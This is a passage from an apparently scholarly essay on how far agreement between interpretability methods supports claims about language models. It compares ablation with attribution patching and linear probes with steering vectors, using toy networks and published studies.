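These calculations assume that the methods agree. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) objects that different kinds of evidence usually conflict. He considers robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because the conflict arises from having several kinds of evidence.

Stegenga's example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians tended to think that it spreads by contact and large droplets, because outbreaks rarely covered long distances and staff seldom caught it unless they cared for patients at close range. Other experts thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, some animal experiments, and an outbreak among passengers on a grounded aeroplane. Health authorities had to decide whether hospital staff needed surgical masks or expensive fitted ones. In 2007 the UK Department of Health appealed to the "balance of evidence"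 in favour of droplets and contact, but Stegenga argues that it had no principled way to weigh one kind of evidence against another.

Stegenga calls results inconsistent when they support opposite conclusions, and incongruous when they are so different in kind that relating them to the same hypothesis requires further assumptions. A probe's accuracy and the effect of an ablation are incongruous. Stegenga also doubts that researchers can easily establish that methods are independent. For instance, scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one, so the two may agree for that reason.

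In the worked example, suppose the first operation is positive and the second is negative. If they are independent, the likelihood ratio is (.9 × .1) / (.3 × .7) ≈ .43, and the probability of the construct falls from .5 to .30. If they share the confound, the same two results raise it to .66. The confound would have made both operations positive, so the split result rules it out, and false positives are rare without it. A researcher who doesn't know how the methods depend on each other therefore can't tell whether the disagreement counts for or against the construct.

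Kuorikoski and Marchionni give the best reply, especially on independence. They argue that researchers need to know only whether two methods share errors that could plausibly produce the particular result, which they can often investigate by experiment. This doesn't require a general test of whether the methods are independent, or a list of every assumption behind them. Agreement between partly independent methods is also some evidence for the result.

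Functional MRI and magnetoencephalography both measure brain activity, the first by tracking oxygen in the blood and the second by tracking the tiny currents that neurons produce. They provide fairly independent evidence that part of the brain is active, but much less independent evidence of what that part does, because both then rely on the same assumptions about where mental functions are located. Neuroscientists came to trust functional MRI before they fully understood its physics, after experiments showed that directly stimulating a macaque's brain reliably changed the images.

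Kuorikoski and Marchionni concede more about conflicting results. If researchers can compare the reliability of their methods, they can count a negative result against the hypothesis just as they count a positive one for it. If they can't, they should suspend judgment, but then they couldn't have drawn a conclusion from agreement either. This seems right, although it offers little help to a health authority that must decide whether to order masks.

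Suspending judgment and collecting more data may not resolve a conflict between methods. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024) argue in *Persistent Evidential Discordance* that lasting disagreement usually comes from a systematic bias, which more data of the same kind will not remove. They recommend tracing each result from the raw data to the final claim to find where the methods differ.

One case is Joseph Weber's search for gravitational waves. In 1969 he reported that heavy aluminium bars had vibrated at the same moments more often than expected by chance. He later placed two bars far apart so that a local disturbance was unlikely to affect both. Other laboratories built their own detectors, and many found nothing. They had used different sensors and different ways of separating signal from noise, and any of these differences could have caused the conflicting results.

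Weber also compared his records with those from a bar at another university and again found many matches. But the two laboratories had recorded times in different time zones, and the vibrations he had matched were four hours apart, so a passing wave could not have caused them. Although the bars were separate, all the matches depended on one analysis. When methods agree, researchers can likewise look for steps the methods share.

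## Ablation and attribution: two estimates of one causal effect

Ablation and attribution can share much more than the single analysis behind Weber's matches. Attribution patching, a widely used form of attribution, uses a gradient to estimate the effect that ablation measures directly by replacing part of a network's activations. Agreement between the two is good evidence that the estimate is accurate, but much weaker evidence for a claim about what the replaced part does.

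### Choosing a replacement

Researchers can't simply take a part out of a network, because later layers need a number in every position. They have to put something in its place, and each choice of replacement assumes something about what it means for the part to be missing.

Suppose one activation in a model is 6 for every favourable film review and 4 for every unfavourable one, that the two kinds of review are equally common, and that the output score equals this activation. For a favourable review, the usual replacements give these results:

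| Method | Replacement | Change in score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −6 | Zero means that no information is present |
| Mean ablation | 5, the average over many reviews | −1 | The average is neutral |
| Resampling ablation | 4 or 6, from a randomly chosen review | −2 or 0 | Random reviews are neutral on average |
| Activation patching | 4, from the same review with "dreadful" in place of "superb" | −2 | The two reviews differ only in what the researcher is studying |

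The activation never differs by more than 2 between reviews, so most of the −6 comes from removing something all reviews share. The activation is never 0 or 5 in this model. Resampling and patching use values that do occur, but combine them with activations from the original review, and that combination may never occur. Resampling also gives different results for different replacements, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used activations from 15 alternative prompts.

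Replacing one part of a model can also change the effect of the other parts. Before a language model calculates its final scores, it rescales its list of numbers to a standard overall size. Removing the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, often reduces the overall size of these numbers, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head on the tokens where it contributed most. The rescaling amplified the remaining numbers on 100% of these tokens after zero ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation and 90.66% after resampling. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct word, even though the head had been raising that score too.

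An average can carry information too. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied a network model of the fruit fly's visual system, wired according to a map of the real one. One experiment kept a few connections intact and replaced the signals in the rest with their averages over the same film the network was processing. In 16 of 20 cases, a small set of intact connections (median size 4.5) seemed to be enough for the network to detect which way a pattern moved. But only three of these sets contained any path from the light-detecting cells to the output. The averages had carried information about the motion, so Dhawan used averages from other films for the main tests.

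The choice of replacement can even reverse a comparison between two explanations. Researchers often try to identify a circuit, a small set of components and connections that performs a task. They replace everything outside the circuit and check how closely the output still matches the full model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, built pairs of equally large circuits and counted how often the circuit that did worse on new prompts scored higher on this check. On a task that requires completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation.

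Part of this difference may arise because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit did worse. Zero ablation did better than mean ablation on another task, indirect object identification, which requires completing a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". When Geng and colleagues compared a published circuit for this task with altered versions of it, the worse circuit scored better on the check in 33.9% of pairs with mean ablation but only 3.9% with zero ablation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had already found that changing the replacement or the output measure could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

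### From patching to a gradient

Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one activation a, with the rest of the calculation held fixed. If a researcher replaces a with a′, the effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a′) − M(a).

Write δ for the change in the activation, a′ − a. If M is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term:

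Δ ≈ ∇M(a)·δ.

For example, suppose the activation consists of two numbers, and changing "superb" to "dreadful" lowers the first by 2 and raises the second by 1. If the gradients for the two numbers are 0.2 and −0.1, the estimated effect is (0.2 × −2) + (−0.1 × 1) = −0.5. For zero ablation, δ is −a, so attribution methods that multiply each activation by its gradient estimate the effect of zero ablation with the sign reversed.

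Attribution patching is faster than exact patching. A model with 70 billion weights has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and exact patching needs a separate run for each (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution patching needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients for all the activations at once.

The derivation also shows that both methods use the same prompts, division of the network into parts, replacement a′ and output measure M. If swapping "superb" for "dreadful" also makes the review sound more like one of a horror film, δ and both estimates include that change. Comparing the estimates tests whether M is close to a straight line between a and a′, but not whether a′ and M were sensible choices.

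### Two toy networks

Suppose a network's output is min(1, a) and a = 3, so the output is 1. Setting a to zero lowers the output to 0, so ablation gives an effect of 1. But the output stays at 1 whenever a is above 1, so a slight change in a at 3 makes no difference. The gradient there is 0, and attribution gives 0 × −3 = 0.

Integrated gradients, a common variant of attribution, resolves the disagreement here with a better approximation. It averages the gradient over points on the path from the replacement value to the original. Between a = 0 and a = 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is ⅓, which gives the correct effect of ⅓ × 3 = 1. With only five evenly spaced points, two fall in the first third, and the estimate is ⅖ × 3 = 1.2.

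Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. Setting a to zero leaves the output at 1, because b is enough by itself. The gradient for a is also 0, because a + b is 2, which is above the maximum of 1. The same is true for b. Ablation and attribution therefore both give a and b individual effects of zero, yet setting both to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0.

Ablating one part alone really does have zero effect, so a more accurate estimate of that effect would not help. The researcher needs to change both parts together. If integrated gradients moves a and b from 0 to 1 at the same time, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each part scores 0.5.

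Patching in the opposite direction also works. Restoring a in a run where a and b are both 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, and attribution gives the same answer. But this direction fails when both parts are necessary. If the output is max(0, a + b − 1), restoring either part alone leaves it at 0, while removing either part from a = b = 1 lowers it from 1 to 0. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts that can replace each other or parts that work only together, depending on the direction.

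### Backup components and self-repair

Language models contain many parts that can replace each other. Attention heads take information from several tokens at once, using weights that add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its weight equally between two tokens carrying the same information. Removing the attention score for one token shifts the weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same. The output changes only after removing both scores.

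Edin and colleagues proved that the gradient for each score almost vanishes in such cases, just as it does for min(1, a + b). They found such cases in every input they tested, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on the thresholds they chose, but in the cases they identified, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately, which is good evidence that the problem is real.

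Whole layers can compensate for each other too. McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-weight model while it completed factual statements. In one example, removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the correct word. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Earlier work on indirect object identification had found backup heads that behave similarly.

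Rushing and Nanda measured this compensation, known as self-repair, for individual heads in several families of models. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next word with the drop in that score after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but its size varied greatly from word to word. It was usually incomplete, though it sometimes exceeded the loss. The rescaling step may account for about 30% of it.

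Under self-repair, whether ablation and attribution agree depends on when the backup responds. If it responds even to slight changes in the original part, both methods will give a small effect. If it responds only when the original part is almost gone, the gradient will be large and the ablation effect small. Researchers usually treat ablation as the correct answer, so they would probably call this disagreement an error in the gradient, even though it is a clue that a backup exists.

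Testing components in pairs would reveal some of these backups, but a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs. Testing pairs would also miss any function that three components can each perform alone.

### How closely the estimates agree

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on models with up to 12 billion weights. It found the most important components more efficiently than the other fast methods they tried, but it missed some important ones for two reasons. The first was saturated attention. When a head already gives one token almost all its attention weight, a slight change in the score has little effect, as in min(1, a). Recalculating the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for later steps, fixed most of these errors.

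The second reason was cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues compared only the rankings of the effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the sizes for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest patching effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The errors were largest for recalling facts, at 42% or more in every model, and were between 15% and 22% for indirect object identification.

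Errors of this size can change which components are included in a circuit. One head in GPT-2, which earlier research had linked to indirect object identification, ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution, because the gradient understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang propose adding the next term of the expansion, ½ δᵀHδ. This correction raised the head to 12th. In one model it reduced the error on the year task from 7.4% to 0.6%, but in another it raised the error on indirect object identification from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for a single step. Dividing the change into five steps reduced that error to 18%. For recalling facts, even five steps made only a modest difference.

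More prompts may not solve the problem either. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. Averaging over prompts won't remove such a consistent error. The paper proposes patching a few components exactly and using the errors in their attribution estimates to correct the estimates for the others. This makes attribution more accurate but less independent of patching, because the researcher has used patching to calibrate it.

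### When the less exact method does better

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that exact patching identified a circuit less accurately than approximations to patching did, which suggests that single-component patching is not the right standard. They tested the methods on a network that they had trained to contain a known circuit, and scored each method by the probability that it would rank a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Exact patching scored 0.28, plain attribution patching 0.73, and two versions of integrated gradients 0.71 and 0.81. Random rankings averaged 0.44.

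Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain some of the difference. But too little data would normally push a score towards chance, not well below it. They also note that exact patching and attribution both estimate the effect of each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. This result came from only one small network, and on GPT-2 exact patching did as well as the others. On a larger model, Qwen-2.5, it did much worse than attribution at both tasks they tried.

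Edin and colleagues provide better evidence that the joint effect matters. They altered the gradient calculation to approximate removing several interacting parts at once. On one of the benchmark's two measures, which rewards finding parts that help the model do the task, their method averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. On the other measure, which also counts parts that hinder the task, their method did about as well as integrated gradients.

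Zhang and Wang later tested how well the same method predicts single-component effects, and it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. A method can therefore agree less with single ablations and still be better at finding circuits. Researchers who judge an attribution method only by its agreement with single ablations could reject it for correctly identifying components that have backups.

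### Matching attribution to the intervention

Attribution patching approximates the effect of a particular replacement, so it may disagree with ablation because the ablation used a different replacement. Dhawan's fly model is small enough that researchers can measure how much this matters. It has 604 types of connection. Dhawan removed each type in turn from ten trained versions of the model and measured the response to motion in two ways.

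When Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with its average over other films, attribution designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of .872 with the true effects, while attribution designed for zero ablation had a correlation of only .126. The mismatch mattered much less for finding the 20 most important connections. The probability of ranking one of these above a connection outside the top 20 was .970 with matched attribution and .933 with mismatched attribution. But the sizes and order of the effects were meaningful only for the replacement that the attribution was designed to approximate.

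The correlation of .872 is better evidence that the gradient approximated one kind of replacement well than that two methods support the same account of how the network detects motion. Exact ablations with different replacements agreed much less with one another. Dhawan listed the 20 most important connections under zero replacement, mean replacement and counterfactual replacement, which uses the signal from another film. On average, only five to seven connections appeared on all three lists.

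Even the true effects of single connections were a poor guide to how the connections worked together. Dhawan kept the highest-ranked connections, set the others to zero, and counted how many were needed to reproduce the network's responses to moving patterns. When the ranking came from exact single ablations, the median was 320 of the 604 connections.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Suppose attribution identifies a circuit for addition, and ablating the circuit makes the model worse at addition. The two methods agree, but the model may need the same components for everything it does. Ruling this out requires discriminant validity, which here means that the circuit should matter more for addition than for other tasks.

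Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five language models with six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used attribution to select the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy on that task and the other five tasks.

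For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set with the same number and types of components, so the circuits passed an ordinary ablation test. But they were hardly specific to their tasks. With a version of integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second attribution method, relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

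Li and Subramani also measured the overlap between circuits, dividing the number of components two circuits had in common by the number that appeared in either. For the same task, the circuits from the two attribution methods had an average overlap of .23. For different tasks, the circuits from integrated gradients had an average overlap of .56. If every circuit had 20 components, two methods applied to one task would share about seven, while one method applied to two tasks would share about 14. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, a shared method produced more agreement than a shared trait.

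Results improved when Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, which are much smaller units. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's. Indirect object identification was an exception, because removing its neurons left accuracy unchanged. The two attribution methods overlapped by only .16 on the same task, but circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, apart from those for two closely related sets of science questions.

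However, the selected neurons varied greatly between examples. The task circuit typically included about 4% of the neurons selected for a single example, but 89% of the larger components. A neuron circuit may therefore describe how the model handles particular sums but little of how it adds in general.

The larger components may still be important. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 components, including 14 MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. These may do general work that all the tasks need. The results count against the claim that such a circuit is the model's mechanism for addition, but the model may still use it when adding.

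### Reading the weights

A more independent operation would be to study the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training and then uses for every input. Researchers can sometimes work out from the weights what a component could do, without having to choose a replacement, an output measure or even a prompt. In the second toy network, the formula min(1, a + b) shows that a and b enter it in the same way and that either could produce the full output, which single ablations and gradients miss.

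For part of their analysis, McGrath and colleagues ran the model normally, took each layer's output and multiplied it by the model's final weights, after the usual rescaling. This shows how much the layer directly raises the score of each possible next word. The method still depends on prompts, because the layer's output does, but it doesn't change the model's computation.

They expected ablation to have at least as large an effect as this direct contribution, since removing a layer should also disrupt any later layers that use its output. In most layers the effect of ablation was smaller, and the two measures were only weakly correlated. They traced the disagreement to later layers that changed their output after the ablation. Attribution patching would have been less helpful here, because its gradient also includes the response of later layers.

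A component's direct contribution leaves out any effect it has by supplying information to later components. Kramár and colleagues note that components at earlier tokens have no direct effect on the next word, although the model may need what they compute. A small direct contribution is therefore poor evidence that a component doesn't matter.

Weights also don't show how a network behaves on a particular input. In the first toy network, the formula is the same whether a is 0.5 or 3, but a slight change in a affects the output only in the first case. The problem is harder in models of real brains, where researchers may know which cells connect but not how strongly. Dhawan cites earlier work showing that wiring alone often doesn't determine a network's activity. The 50 trained versions of the fly model, for example, have the same wiring but learned different connection strengths. Silencing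 the same eight types of motion-detecting cell almost eliminated the correct responses in 40 versions, but two still met Dhawan's criterion for normal behaviour.

### Which rival explanations remain

Suppose a researcher patches one layer of the film-review model with activations from the "dreadful" version and the score falls by 0.5. Attribution patching predicts a change of −0.45. This close match is fairly good evidence that the gradient estimate holds for more than tiny changes, and that the ablation effect doesn't come mainly from a sudden breakdown when the activation moves far from its original value.

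Other explanations would produce the same match, and each needs a different test:

| Rival explanation | Why the two estimates could still agree | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement also changes the apparent genre | Both use the same change in activation | Patch from a review that differs in sentiment but not in genre |
| The layer is needed to complete any sentence | Both measure its effect on this task only | Ablate it during unrelated tasks |
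| The layer only passes on the word "superb" | Both measure how much the layer matters, not what it represents | Use reviews that express the same opinion in different words |

If both estimates are close to zero, the researcher needs another test, because the layer might be irrelevant or another layer might be able to perform the same function. Removing the two layers together could separate these explanations, provided that the researcher chooses the right second layer and no third layer can also perform that function.

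## Probes and steering: reading a direction and writing to it

Once ablation or attribution has shown that a layer matters for a task, researchers often use probes and steering to find out what the layer represents. A probe reads a concept such as sentiment by measuring how far an activation lies along a direction. Steering writes to a direction by pushing the activation along it. Researchers often compute both directions from the same labelled examples, which mathematically guarantees some agreement between them. Success with both methods is then weaker evidence than it may seem that the network represents sentiment at that layer.

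### What a probe's accuracy shows

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by the matching weight in w, then adds up the results and a constant b. It converts this sum, w·h + b, to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). A sum of 0 gives a probability of .5, and a sum of 2.6 gives .93.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. If the probe gives a review a 0.93 probability of being favourable, the penalty is 0.07 if the label is "favourable" and 2.66 if it is "unfavourable".

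High accuracy on new reviews shows that a weighted sum can extract information about sentiment from the activation, but not that the network uses this information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the difference with a toy network that takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. A probe can recover x perfectly from h₁, although h₁ has no connection to the output.

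A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. Their probes had to identify each word's part of speech from its activation, choosing among 45 tags. For comparison, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary received a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. Knowing grammar can't help with this task, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

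| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was hardly better than the linear one at tagging parts of speech but far better at memorising random tags, so its accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

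That result also points to a weakness of control tasks. Accuracy on random tags is supposed to measure only the probe's ability to memorise, but it also depends on how clearly the activation identifies each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises this assumption after its own probe reached 74.48% on a control task. That score made the probe the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

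Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. To control for this, it also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better than their controls, so position alone does not explain their performance.

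None of these controls can show whether the network uses what the probe reads. In the toy network, h₁ and h₃ are always equal, so no probe could distinguish the one the network uses from the one it doesn't.

### What a steering effect shows

Researchers commonly make a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe a version for multiple-choice questions. They run each question through the model twice, once with the answer that shows the desired behaviour and once with the other answer. The steering vector is μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation over all the questions with the desired answers and μ₀ is the average with the other answers. In a new run, they replace an activation h with h + λ(μ₁ − μ₀), where λ sets the strength.

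A change in the output shows that later layers respond to this push, but the network may never produce such a push on its own. In the toy network, h₂ is 0 for every input and so plays no part in normal operation, yet an experimenter can steer the network with it, because adding 1 to h₂ raises the output by 2.

The average difference would not identify h₂, which is 0 in both groups. But even a push along a direction the network uses can be too large to resemble anything the network does naturally. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) steered four models towards topics such as yoga and coffee. At very high strengths, every method it tested made the models repeat themselves, often without mentioning the topic.

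### How the two directions are related

Suppose the activations for favourable and unfavourable reviews have averages μ₁ and μ₀ and scatter around them in the same way, with covariance matrix Σ. Write Δμ for the steering vector, μ₁ − μ₀. A good probe should give the two groups very different average scores, relative to how much scores vary within each group. The gap between the average scores is w·Δμ, and the variance within a group is wᵀΣw, so the probe should maximise

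(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

If we substitute u = Σ^½w, this ratio becomes (u·Σ^−½Δμ)² / (u·u), which is largest when u points along Σ^−½Δμ. Converting back to w gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

This is the Fisher discriminant, the standard linear discriminant probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a probe trained by logistic regression approaches the same direction if both groups follow normal distributions with equal covariance. With fewer examples than dimensions, as is usual for language models, the logistic regression probe may point in a different direction.

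For example, suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances 1 and 4, and the averages differ by (1, 1). The steering vector is (1, 1). The probe divides each difference by its variance and points along (1, 0.25), because the second number is noisier and so less useful for telling the groups apart. The cosine between the two vectors is

(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / (√2 × √1.0625) ≈ .86.

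If the groups follow normal distributions, the probe direction classifies about 71% of reviews correctly and the steering direction about 67%.

The vectors can differ more if the numbers are correlated. Suppose both have variance 1 and a correlation of .8, and the groups differ only in the first, so that Δμ = (1, 0). The best probe then points along (1, −0.8). It subtracts 0.8 times the second number because that cancels some of the noise in the first. This helps in reading the activation, but steering along the probe direction also pushes the second number down, although the groups don't differ in it.

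However, some agreement between the probe and the steering vector is guaranteed. Steering with strength λ > 0 raises the score of the probe w = Σ⁻¹Δμ by λ(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ), which is positive for any non-zero Δμ if Σ has an inverse. Even if someone labelled the reviews by tossing a coin, the two averages would differ slightly by chance. The probe and steering vector computed from those labels would still be less than 90 degrees apart, and steering would raise the probe's score. Neither fact is evidence that the network represents anything. Only the network's output can provide a separate test, and a confound can affect that too.

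### When the positive prompts are also longer

Suppose a third number in the activation tracks the length of a review. It has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other two. If favourable reviews are 2 units longer on average, Δμ and the steering vector both become (1, 1, 2), and the probe points along (1, 0.25, 2).

Both vectors now depend heavily on length. Making a review favourable without changing its length raises the probe's score by 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, but making it 2 units longer raises the score by 4. The probe therefore ranks a long unfavourable review above a short favourable one. Steering changes the length number twice as much as either of the others. If the network has learned that long reviews tend to end in praise, this change could make "good" more likely even if later layers do not use the first two numbers.

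The same holds in any number of dimensions. If s is the part of the average difference that comes from sentiment and ℓ is the part that comes from length, the steering vector is s + ℓ and the probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹s + Σ⁻¹ℓ. Testing on new reviews from the same source won't reveal the effect of length if favourable reviews are longer there too. Matching the lengths of favourable and unfavourable reviews removes ℓ from both vectors.

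### Good probes that steer badly

The direction that reads a concept best is often poor for steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for both tasks on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. For steering, another language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2, separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one rating is low.

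| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | .942 | .239 |
| Linear probe | .940 | .098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | .938 | .543 |
| Sparse autoencoder | .695 | .165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by detection | .917 | .157 |
| Word counts | .914 | – |
| Asking the model in the prompt | .929 | .894 |

The probe and the difference between averages were equally good at detection, but the probe's steering score was less than half as high. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions without labels, also showed that better detection doesn't always bring better steering. Choosing their directions by how well they detected each concept greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later got much better steering from sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?* by selecting and labelling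 the directions differently. A low steering score may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong direction, so it is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the concept.

The classifier based on word counts was almost as accurate as the probe, although it did not use the models' activations. Another language model had written the texts that contained each concept, and most of these texts could evidently be identified by their vocabulary. A probe's accuracy at detecting a concept may therefore partly reflect the words in the texts.

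Bhalla and colleagues found an even larger gap. Their probes identified all ten topics with 100% accuracy in every model, but steering with them required large changes to the activations before the models mentioned a topic reliably. The logit lens, which uses the model's output weights to translate activations into words, needed much smaller changes. The scoring favoured the logit lens, because a success meant that the topic word appeared, and the logit lens pushes towards specific words. Still, Bhalla and colleagues think the probes and steering vectors had often learned spurious correlations in their training sentences. They attribute the similar directions of the probes and steering vectors to the shared training data.

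Comparisons like these leave open whether a direction steers better because it represents the concept better or because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker dealt with this by comparing directions at the same side effect, which they measured by how much steering changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using a family of directions between the probe and the steering vector:

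w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ now controls how much the direction takes the covariance into account. In the earlier example with variances 1 and 4, λ = 0 gives (1, 0.25), λ = 4 gives (1, 0.625), and very large values approach (1, 1).

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering lay closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing did. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations when the layer also varied. The best probes had an AUROC of .96 to .98, compared with .60 to .89 for the difference between averages. But for truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between averages. Directions at the probe end of the family had a cosine of .25 to .46 with that difference, compared with .86 in the two-number example.

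Sadeghi and Becker predicted most of this pattern by assuming that the model responds only to the part of the push that lies along Δμ. The predicted and measured effects correlated at .91 to 1.00 across the family. This supports the idea that a probe gains accuracy from directions that help cancel noise but hardly affect behaviour.

### Steering that works on average

An average steering effect can also hide large differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors in two models on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or opinions. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths and measured how quickly the desired answer's score rose relative to the other answer's. On several datasets, steering lowered the desired answer's relative score for almost half the questions.

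Part of the variation came from how the answers were presented. A model might be easier to steer towards the desired answer when it was option A than when it was option B, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and the two words in the training data, so these differences should have largely cancelled out in the steering vector. The bias was in how the models responded to the steering vector, and it varied between datasets. The researchers point out that balancing the data therefore can't fix it.

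In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used 36 of these datasets to look for ways to predict which behaviours are steerable. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions and the two groups were well separated along the steering vector. Concepts that are easy to read therefore tend to be easier to write to, even if the best directions for the two tasks differ. But this link may partly reflect the data, since a dataset with a clearly defined behaviour could produce both better separation and better steering.

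Braun also made steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the one direction the network uses for a behaviour.

### A direction that passes both tests

Researchers sometimes train a direction for its effect on the output. In distributed alignment search, they patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, and adjust the direction until the patch changes the output as they want. Such subspace patching can produce a direction that a probe can read and that steers the network, even though the network doesn't use it.

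The toy network has such a direction, which combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Suppose the current input is 1 and the researcher patches from a run where the input is 5. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) in the current run and (5, 0, 5) in the other. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and patching along h₁ + h₂ adds half of that to h₁ and half to h₂, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5, even though h₃, which normally carries the input to the output, hasn't changed.

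| Direction | Can a probe read x from it? | Does pushing along it change the output? | Does it normally carry x to the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes | No | No |
| h₂ | No | Yes | No |
| h₃ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| h₁ + h₂ | Yes | Yes | No |

The combined direction gets its information from h₁ and its effect from h₂. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found an example in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, a name-completion task. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry information about the order of the names, then measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction would remove the preference.

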